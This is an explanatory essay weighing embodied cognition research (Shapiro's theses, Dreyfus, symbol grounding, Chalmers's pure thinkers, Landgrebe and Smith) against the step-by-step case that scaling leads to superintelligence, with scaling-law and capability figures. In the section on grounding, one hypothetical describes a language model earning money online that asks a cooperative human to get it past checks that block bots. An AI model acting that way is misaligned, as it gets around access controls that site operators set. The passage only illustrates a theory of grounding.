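# Does embodied cognition research weaken the case that scaling computation yields superintelligence?

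## What embodied cognition claims and what the case for scaling claims

Embodied cognition is a research programme in philosophy, psychology, robotics and neighbouring fields. Its supporters hold that an agent's body, and its interaction with its surroundings, shape or partly make up its thinking. The programme took form between about 1980 and the late 1990s, largely in protest against the view of the mind as a computer. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people who expect superintelligence think AI companies will reach it by scaling, which means improving AI systems mainly through larger models, more data and more computation, both in training and when the system runs. Most of these systems have no body, meaning no sensors or limbs in the physical world, though they may use text, images, software tools and simulations.

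Whether embodied cognition conflicts with the case for scaling depends on which claim about the body is true and which step in the scaling argument that claim affects.

### The view that embodied cognition opposes

Embodied cognition is opposed to computationalism, the doctrine that mental processes are computations carried out by the brain. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, explains computationalism with a calculator. Given the symbols "2", "+" and "3", the calculator responds to their shapes by following rules and produces a "5", but only the user attaches a meaning to the result. On the traditional account, thinking works the same way. Sense organs turn stimulation into a code, the nervous system transforms the code by rules, and some of the products drive the muscles.

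On the traditional view, the body supplies inputs and carries out outputs, and another source of the same inputs would do as well. If a psychologist could feed an animal's nervous system exactly the code it would have received while roaming a jungle, then on this view its thinking in the laboratory would be the same as its thinking in the jungle. A text-only model, a language model that learns from written text and not from images, sound or movement, is close to the extreme case of replacing the body with another source of input.

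Researchers grew dissatisfied with the computational view partly for practical reasons. Shapiro recounts that its best results came from tasks like chess and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which reduce easily to rules, while robots that worked by manipulating symbols could take days to plot a course through a busy room. Philosophers also objected that nobody had explained how symbols in the head come to be about anything (the symbol grounding problem).

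Only some of these complaints apply to present-day AI. Language models are neural networks, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes as computing without evident symbols or explicit rules. The objection to symbol manipulation therefore mostly doesn't apply to them, but the objection to treating the mind as isolated from the world still does.

### Four branches

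"Embodied cognition" often refers to four related ideas. In the narrow sense, it refers to cognition's dependence on the body itself. Human hearing, for example, uses the physical distance between the ears directly, so the nervous system doesn't need to represent it. *Embedded* cognition refers to how people make mental work easier by arranging their surroundings. For example, children are better at finding a quarter of eight when they can handle pieces of pie than when they only look at them.

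Supporters of *extended* cognition go further and count such props as parts of the mind. Their standard example is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease, who uses a notebook to look up a museum address that another visitor would remember. *Enactive* cognition is the view that thinking arises from sensorimotor coupling, the continuous loop in which movement changes what an agent senses and sensing guides its next movement. On this view, someone who walks around a table learns its shape from the way the view changes, without first building an inner model of it.

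### Three theses

The philosopher Shapiro has also sorted the programme's claims into three theses, which he calls conceptualization, replacement and constitution. A researcher may hold more than one.

*Conceptualization* is the thesis that an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that people understand unfamiliar things through metaphor. The chain of metaphors has to end somewhere, and they think it ends in basic concepts such as *up* and *front*, which come from moving an upright body around. They question what *up* could mean to a spherical being that lives outside any gravitational field. This part of their case is speculative because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is no such being to test. Even if they are right, Shapiro points out that the spherical being might still have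 a concept of happiness, just not one based on *up*. Its concepts would differ from ours but would not obviously be worse.

*Replacement* is the more radical thesis that cognitive science should replace notions such as symbol, representation and inference with others. Its proponents' favourite model is the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. As the steam valve opens, a spindle turns faster and two balls on it fly outwards and rise, which closes the valve. The spindle then slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The engine holds its speed although, on the usual reading, nothing in the mechanism represents that speed or calculates a correction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots in the same spirit. In one of them, Allen, sensors connected directly to three competing mechanisms, for avoiding obstacles, wandering and exploring, and their competition produced flexible navigation.

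Brooks expected explanations of this kind to scale up to most of cognition, and so did the psychologist Esther Thelen, who explained infants' stepping by the springiness of their legs. That expectation is the weak point of the replacement thesis, because some tasks are what the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call "representation-hungry", such as thinking about unicorns or about what would happen if one sawed through a tree from a particular side. An agent cannot use the world in place of an internal model when it is thinking about things that are not in the world. Mathematics, long-range planning and engineering design look like tasks of this sort, and a superintelligence would have to excel at them. The replacement thesis would have to hold for such tasks to weaken the case for scaling, but the best evidence for it comes from steering and stepping.

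*Constitution* is the thesis that the body, and perhaps some of its surroundings, is literally part of a cognitive system. A body part has a constitutive role if it is part of the thinking itself, and a causal role if it only influences the thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is an ingredient. The encyclopedia's older entry, *Embodied Cognition* (2011), counts cognition as embodied if the body plays a significant role of either kind, so a good deal of research can support "embodied cognition" without supporting constitution.

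One argument for constitution starts from coupling in the mathematical sense. Two things form a coupled system when the equation for each contains a term for the other, as in the standard model of prey *x* and predators *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *dy*

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants, and neither population's changes can be understood without the other. Some theorists reason that a brain, a body and their surroundings likewise form a single cognitive system because they continuously influence one another. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. They say a bowling ball's spin interacts with the surface of the alley, but the spinning does not extend into the alley. Defenders reply that a causal link alone is not enough. On their view, when a writer works out an idea by scribbling and rereading, the paper belongs to the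 system because it is part of the loop that produces the idea, while the noise of the pencil is not part of that loop.

According to the argument from Otto's notebook, the notebook counts as memory if it does the job that memory does in other people. Shapiro has noticed that this argument fits poorly with embodied cognition. It works only if function matters and material does not, in which case bodies as such do not matter either. This suits supporters of scaling, since a file that a language model writes and later rereads would also count as memory.

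If the body is only a cause of human thinking, something else with the same effect could take its place in an AI, perhaps a simulator or text written by people with bodies. If the body is a constituent of human thinking, removing it removes part of that thinking. But this is a fact about humans, and concluding that nothing without a body can be intelligent requires a further premise, that intelligence can't arise in any other way.

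### The case for scaling, step by step

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The most common definition today is close to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. If a body turns out to be necessary for only a few intellectual activities, a machine without one could still meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

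The argument that scaling leads to such a system has four steps:

1. Performance improves predictably with computation.
2. The improvement carries over to general ability.
3. Nothing stops the improvement at the human level.
4. AI that does AI research speeds the improvement up.

The fourth claim comes from Good. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design even better ones. David Chalmers later stated this argument for an intelligence explosion more carefully.

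The first step in the case for scaling is that performance improves predictably. "Performance" here originally meant loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns in this way to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text. Lower loss is better.

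In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the loss of language models fell along a smooth power law as computation grew. With a term for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, such a law has the form

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* · *C*^(−α)

where *C* is computation, *L*∞ is the floor, *A* is a constant and α is the exponent. The second term is the reducible loss. The 2020 work put the exponent for computation at about 0.05. Ten times the computation then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so that 89% of it remains. To halve it takes 2^20 times the computation, roughly a million times. The law promises steady progress at a steeply rising price.

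Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text, and that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. The exponents in their fit imply that loss falls more steeply, with ten times the computation leaving about 70% of the reducible loss.

Both papers still explain why companies bet on scale, but computation in a single training run does not account for most of what has happened since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to loss figures released by OpenAI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Computation alone hardly explains this change. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an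 article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that McCandlish, who is now at Anthropic, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations in training, often far less, and that Kaplan credited algorithmic progress.

Data has also mattered. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Computation remains scarce and valuable because companies use it for experiments, synthetic data and further training, and "scaling" now means more than larger training runs on more text.

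**Step 2: from loss to general ability.** Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the strongest statement of this step in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He holds that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, better prediction should improve every ability.

By 2026, though, companies were scaling several things besides prediction. After pretraining, the first stage of training, they use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Models also reason for longer before they answer, use software tools, and work in teams of agents that split up a job. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model use it.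 Much of the progress has come from the later stages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's curve as evidence that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off.

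Kaplan, by now Anthropic's chief science officer, took up the relation between loss and ability in December 2026. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits to how low pretraining loss may go. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. Two of them are about policy: developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, and a cap might push them towards heavier reinforcement learning. The third bears directly on step 2. Pretraining loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 gives the figures, with ability scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number:

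| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but their ability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound.

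Abilities have improved more than loss alone would suggest, which helps the case for scaling. But the smooth law in step 1 predicts only loss, and the case is weaker because that law does not predict which abilities will arrive when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, and a capability index measures only what its benchmarks test. The evidence that improvement carries over is therefore strong for tasks that can be given to a computer and scored, but weaker for everything else. A critic inspired by embodied cognition would look first at those other tasks.

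The third step in the case for scaling is that nothing stops improvement at the human level. Nothing in the loss marks the point at which a model equals a person. The loss curve flattens only as it nears a floor set by the unpredictability of text, and nobody knows where that floor is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself concedes. When answers can be checked, reinforcement learning makes model performance even less dependent on human performance, because it rewards correct answers whether or not any person could have found them.

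Mathematics is the clearest case of better prediction leading to greater ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises figures OpenAI released of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI also said that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are losses per token in natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, which looks small beside the difference in what the two models can do. The inference from better prediction to greater ability is less secure for skills that leave few written records and have no easy test of success, including many bodily skills.

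**Step 4 is AI that speeds up AI research.** This has begun, but how much it contributes is disputed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks had recently about doubled, and judged that most of the speed-up likely came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's scores also began to climb twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. On this view, Anthropic's later speed-up may be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, arriving about a year after OpenAI's.

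Speeding up one part of AI development speeds up overall progress by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of the labour, better algorithms require computation for experiments as well as labour, and progress also comes from larger training runs and more data.

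### Four ways in which a body could matter

People who cite embodied cognition to argue against the prospect of superintelligence may be making any of four claims, some much stronger than others.

The *impossibility claim* is that no system without a body can be generally intelligent, however much computation it has. This would break step 2, because loss could keep falling and scores rising without producing general ability. Replacement leads most naturally to this claim, since if thinking is not computation, more computation is irrelevant. Constitution also leads to it if one adds the premise that intelligence cannot arise any other way. Step 4 might partly survive, because a system could be useful in AI research without being generally intelligent.

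The *domain claim* is that lacking a body limits a system only in some areas, such as perception and physical skill. If so, step 2 holds for some abilities and fails for others, and where it fails, step 3 cannot apply. Conceptualization fits this claim. The definition of superintelligence matters here, because a machine that outdoes everyone at science but cannot tie a shoelace may well qualify if the definition covers nearly all intellectual tasks, but not if it covers all human abilities. The limit could be temporary if engineers can add a body and physical skill improves with scale.

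A third possibility, the *efficiency claim*, is that reaching intelligence without a body takes more computation or data. The curve of step 1 would still hold, but each point on it would require more of them. Under the power law with an exponent of 0.05, a body that cut the reducible loss by 11% would help as much as a tenfold increase in computation. Lacking such a body would be a large handicap but not a permanent barrier. In the small models that Patel and Han trained, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as a slightly more than tenfold increase in computation.

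The *speed claim* is that the need to act and experiment in the physical world limits how fast a superhuman system can advance. It is compatible with the first three steps but weakens the fourth. A system might design better chips or drugs in an afternoon, then wait months for a factory or a clinical trial. This claim depends least of the four on whether the system has a body, since a robot scientist would also have to wait for the trial.

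## Arguments that thinking needs senses or a living body

The claim that general intelligence is impossible without a body would most weaken the case for scaling, because if it is true, no amount of computation alone is enough. Some of its defenders argue that thinking depends on senses and bodily skill, in which case a robot might succeed where a chatbot fails. Others argue that thinking depends on being alive, or on a kind of complexity that only natural systems have, in which case a robot controlled by a computer would fail too.

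### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus opened the modern debate in 1972 with *What Computers Can't Do*. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had described everyday action as skilled involvement with the world that mostly needs no deliberate reasoning. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

1. People act intelligently because they notice what matters in a situation, usually without consulting rules.
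2. Nobody can turn this sense of relevance into a complete set of facts and rules, because each rule would need further rules about when to apply it.
3. People acquire it by having a body, a childhood and a culture.
4. A computer has only facts and rules.
5. Therefore a computer cannot acquire general intelligence.

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, Fjelland (2024) sides with Dreyfus and discusses the example of how long to pause in a conversation. The right length differs between a memorial dinner and an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and it may change again if the other person looks at a phone.

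Premise 4 described the AI of 1972 fairly well, but it does not describe systems that learn. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook, remarked that Dreyfus's title should have referred only to rule-based systems "without learning". Dreyfus did consider neural networks in a later edition. He argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs, which makes his argument depend mainly on premise 3. But premise 3 is about how people acquire their sense of relevance, and there may be other ways to acquire it. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, suggests that training on vast amounts of text gives language models much of the background that Dreyfus thought they would lack. If so, they get it indirectly, from text written by people with bodies.

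### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a system could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who use it. This is the symbol grounding problem. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, recounts Harnad's analogy of a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up one word after another and will only ever find more Chinese words. Applied to language models, the argument is this:

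1. A symbol means something to a system only if something other than further symbols connects it to the thing it is about.
2. Only sensing and acting can make that connection.
3. A text-only model does neither.
4. Therefore its words mean nothing to it.

The conclusion is about meaning and doesn't settle what the model can do. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that any system with access only to the form of language would also fail a sufficiently sensitive test of performance. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands talk through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the line and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk, but when the islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot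 help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

Chalmers disputes premise 2. The word "Obama" appears in a text partly because of Obama himself, through a chain of people who met him, reported on him and wrote about him. Most people can think about Obama only because such a chain connects them to him, and Chalmers sees no obvious reason why it could not connect a language model to him too. The octopus is also a poor stand-in for today's models, because it has overheard two people chatting, while a large model learns from millions of descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. Researchers can test how much a system can learn about the physical world from such descriptions.

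According to Bakshi, Harnad thinks that adding images to a language model merely replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image dictionary, in which the images are one more statistical code. Harnad's solution is a robot that can pick out and handle the things its words refer to. So the three premises, if true, give engineers a reason to connect language models to robots, but they do not show that the result would fall short.

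### Chalmers's pure thinkers

Chalmers mainly argues against the *sense-thought thesis*, which holds that a being can think only if it has, or once had, the capacity to sense. He counts outside input, sensory experience, picture-like representation or the body's sense of its own position as sensing. This broad definition makes the requirement easier to meet and the thesis therefore harder to refute.

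The claim that thinking needs senses could be true of humans and false of other possible thinkers. Chalmers knows of no person who lacked every sense from birth, and he doubts that such a person would ever learn to think. The version that covers AI says that every possible thinker needs senses, which even Aristotle and Aquinas rejected. They held that humans need senses to think but that angels do not.

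A *pure thinker*, in Chalmers's terms, is a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, in which a man comes into existence floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers prefers the example of an AI system that begins with arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He reasons that such a system seems conceivable, and that what seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference.

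A defeater might be a discovery about the hidden nature of thinking, like the discovery that water is H2O. If all thinking turned out to consist partly of sensing, a pure thinker would be impossible even if people could easily imagine one. Chalmers examines five possible defeaters, each with a strong version about all thinking and a weak version about some thinking.

| Candidate | Strong version | Weak version | Chalmers's objection to the strong version |
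|---|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation is part of every concept | It is part of some concepts, such as *red* | Research on people favours non-sensory representations for abstract subjects such as mathematics |
| Externalism | Relations to the environment are part of all thought | They are part of some thought, such as thought about water | The usual thought experiments leave "two plus two is four" untouched |
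| Extended mind | Active use of outside tools is part of all thinking | It is part of some thinking | The standard argument assumes that some thinking uses no such tools |
| Embodied mind | Bodily processes are part of all thinking | They are part of some thinking | Recent reviews find the weak version much more plausible |
| Enactive mind | Bodily movement is part of all thinking | It is part of some thinking | Arithmetic may require mental action, but hardly movement |

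Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker. Chalmers helped create the theory of the extended mind, and he says he and Andy Clark argued only for its weak version.

A pure thinker still could not fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *loud*. It would lack practical concepts such as *walking* and *dancing*, and would not know how to ride a bicycle. The concept of space is a harder case. Chalmers thinks part of the ordinary concept comes from perceiving space, so a pure thinker might have only the mathematical structure that physics uses. It also could not think "that one there" about an object in view, and without any causal link to the outside world, it arguably could not think about Obama or water as such.

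Language restores some of this. A being that also receives and produces text could think about Obama and water through other people's words, and learn science and history from testimony. But, as a mild form of the domain claim holds, it would still have only a partial grasp of *red*, like Mary, the imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black and white room.

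Chalmers calls his arguments "far from conclusive", and being able to conceive of a machine is a poor guide to whether it can be built, since people have conceived of perpetual motion machines. His arguments show that nothing yet known about thinking makes all of it depend on the senses. They leave open how a system without senses would learn to think, and how much data and computation that would take.

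### Understanding and capability

If thinking has a hidden ingredient that AI lacks, an AI system might pass every ordinary test for thinking and still be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He says that a system that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks.

The distinction matters even less for superintelligence, because the usual definitions concern performance. A machine that designs better chips than any engineer has surpassed engineers at chip design, whether or not it understands chips or is conscious. The grounding argument's conclusion, that a model's words mean nothing to it, could therefore be true without undermining any of the four steps in the case for scaling. If a lack of understanding limits such a system, it must cause the system to fail at some tasks. Bender and Koller accept that they need to show such tasks exist, so their version of the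 argument is more useful here.

Chalmers also asks whether senses improve performance on tasks that are not about the senses. OpenAI gave law school exams and similar tests to two versions of GPT-4, one trained with images and one without, and they scored about the same. Chalmers expects that, in general, two powerful models will do equally well on text tasks if they receive the same information, one as images and the other spelled out in text. The GPT-4 comparison is weak support for this, because a lack of senses would matter least on written exams. The prediction also assumes that someone has written down everything the images contain, but much of what a body feels has never been written down.

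### Organisms and the uses of a screwdriver

The arguments so far could be met by giving an AI system senses and limbs. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that this would not be enough. Their case is based on affordances, the possibilities for action that a situation offers an agent. A screwdriver can turn a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or serve as a weapon. They argue that nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce the next use from those already known. General intelligence includes finding new uses, but an algorithm, they say, can find only those within the possibilities fixed by its design. An organism can find uses beyond these, on their account, because it has to keep itself alive, so it has goals of its own and things in its surroundings matter to it.

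The argument is weakest where it infers that a machine cannot find new uses for an object because the uses cannot all be listed. People cannot list every use of a screwdriver either. They find one when they need it, and a machine would only have to do the same. A fixed design does not obviously prevent this. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, but its possible outputs include a description of every use that anyone could put into words, so the practical question is whether it picks a good one when needed. The point about goals is stronger, since present systems get theirs from developers and users. That makes them less autonomous than a bacterium, but not obviously worse at solving the problems people give them.

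### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The most ambitious impossibility argument comes from a mathematician and a philosopher, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which first appeared in 2022. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in numbered steps, which shorten to four:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
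2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Complex systems, in the technical sense used here, draw energy from outside, change their own parts and boundaries, and magnify small differences. They are also non-ergodic, a property that is now central to Landgrebe and Smith's argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

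In an ergodic process, the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The two averages come apart:

average growth factor across many players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

long-run growth factor for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

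Average wealth grows by 5% a round, yet almost every player loses about 5% a round and drifts towards ruin. A population's average can therefore be a misleading guide to what happens to any one member over time.

Machine learning relies on averages of this sort. Training looks for a function *f* that makes the average error on *n* examples small:

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the error. Developers treat this figure as an estimate of the error the system will make in use. The estimate is reliable if the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition is never met for human beings and their surroundings, because both keep changing in ways that have no precedent.

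Landgrebe and Smith are right that a low training error then guarantees nothing. But their conclusion requires failure, which doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee of success. Non-ergodicity by itself also doesn't put a process beyond mathematics, since the two lines above describe the gamble completely. They grant that the example is simple and say that real complex systems are different. If so, much of their argument has to rest on the other features of complex systems.

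Rapaport mainly objects to Landgrebe and Smith's claim that modelling complex systems is impossible. He separates an *epistemic cannot* (nobody currently knows how to do it) from a *logical cannot* (no method could exist). Landgrebe and Smith assert the second and compare it with the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Rapaport says Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof and rely instead on the limits of present mathematics and the opinions of eminent physicists. He also doubts that a machine would need an accurate model, because people get by with incomplete ones.

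Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never asked for a perfect model. On their view, nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error. Saba (2022), in a review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, finds much of the book convincing but argues that engineers can build things they cannot model, a point this answer does not address. A program that rewrites itself as it runs may be impossible to predict mathematically and still run on an ordinary computer. Language models are a fairly good example of something built without such a model, since nobody wrote down a theory of conversation and then implemented it.

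Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, challenges the claim that humans can cope with complex systems and computers cannot. If coping means doing as well as one would with accurate models of the weather and the stock market, then humans don't cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because they can't reliably predict the weather. If coping means muddling through with rules of thumb, computers can do that too. Landgrebe and Smith reject this reconstruction of their argument, but the dilemma still applies to anyone who treats human success as evidence of something beyond computation.

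Simon also distinguishes copying a particular brain from building something of the same general kind. Meteorologists can simulate a typical hurricane even though nobody can forecast a given hurricane's exact path for long. He compares machine intelligence to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but that musicians still used to make real music. Superintelligence requires even less similarity to the brain than Simon's argument does, because a system can outdo people at a task by working quite differently. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, and deny only that this makes it more intelligent.

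In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to compute the dynamics of a brain, which would involve roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They are materialists, and they do not claim that these dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They also accept that language models are partial models of a complex system, so the remaining dispute is how far partial models can go, which experiments can test. They make the risky prediction that machines will fail on sequences of text that are absent from their training data. A proof that no mathematician had found is such a sequence, so the new mathematical results from OpenAI's models already count against this prediction.

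Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence on the other side. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests cannot show that models lack the ability. Their argument closest to embodied cognition, which they make only briefly, is that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and leaves no data from which a machine could learn. Text may contain no such data, but a robot can record its own movements and their results.

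### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend a middle position in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as whatever gives symbols consistent meanings tied to something outside the symbols. From five published definitions of intelligence, they extract four properties that they consider together sufficient for intelligence: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience.

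Ma and Narayanan argue that prediction needs no grounding, as language models have shown, but that motivation does, because an agent has to rank some states above others and symbols alone don't provide a ranking. In their view, an agent must act and observe the results to understand causality, but a digital environment with consistent rules is enough for this. Learning from experience combines a ranking of states with a way of reaching the better ones, and programs have done this at a superhuman level in chess and Go. They give the example of a language model that must earn a set amount of money online. It writes and sells software, compares the returns from different kinds of work, and asks a cooperative human to get it past the checks that block bots.

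Much depends on their definitions, as they acknowledge. If winning and losing at Go are enough to ground a program's values, grounding is easy to achieve, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers would provide it and AI companies already use that method heavily. Ma and Narayanan take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning. They concede that learning physical intuition without a body would be extremely inefficient, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to get it. This is the efficiency claim applied to one domain, though they add that a system could be intelligent without physical intuition.

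*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. The report, which grew out of an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, suggests that a body might turn the "simulated" general intelligence that language models may already show into "actual" general intelligence. It does not specify what an actual general intelligence could do that a simulated one could not, so the distinction as drawn has no bearing on capability.

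The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it has a body with physical constraints and exchanges signals with its surroundings through sensors and actuators. Ma and Narayanan would call the same system digital. If a simulated body is enough, companies can meet the requirement with software and more computation. The requirement would then change what they should scale, but it wouldn't prevent them from scaling.

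### Every known intelligent being has a body

Fellous and colleagues base their hypothesis largely on the observation that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They add that complex behaviour shows an evolutionary continuity from animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees to humans. Ma and Narayanan reply that this observation does not show that intelligence requires a body. They argue that survival is a hard, long-running goal in a changing environment, and that some other goal of similar difficulty might also require intelligence.

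A little probability shows how weak the observation is as evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that general intelligence requires a body, and *E* the fact that every intelligent being produced by evolution has one. If *H* is true, *E* is certain. But *E* is just as certain if *H* is false, because evolution works on organisms and all organisms have bodies. The ratio

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

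is therefore about 1, and by Bayes' rule evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's confidence in *H*. A naturalist in 1800 could have observed with equal accuracy that every known creature capable of powered flight flapped its wings.

Only systems without bodies could distinguish the two possibilities, and the phrase "everyone agrees on" excludes them. Fellous and colleagues also suggest defining intelligence broadly as behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. That definition makes a body necessary, but only because it mentions organisms.

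Bakshi, a lawyer who draws on anthropology, law and economics as well as AI research, acknowledges more openly that the field works from a sample of one, because human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. To avoid mistaking human peculiarities for requirements, he lists a constraint only if every general intelligence would have to meet it. He includes embodiment, but finds that the evidence does not establish the strong claim that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence. He instead defends the moderate claim that bodily experience provides some mental structures that training on language alone cannot. That claim is too weak to make embodiment a requirement by his own test, since a general intelligence might manage without those structures or acquire them from other kinds of data.

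Bakshi still thinks scaling alone will fail, because he counts 23 separate constraints and argues that progress on one does not bring progress on the others. Most of them concern abilities that do not obviously require a body, such as causal reasoning and taking part in institutions.

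## Arguments that intelligence cannot grow in isolation from the world

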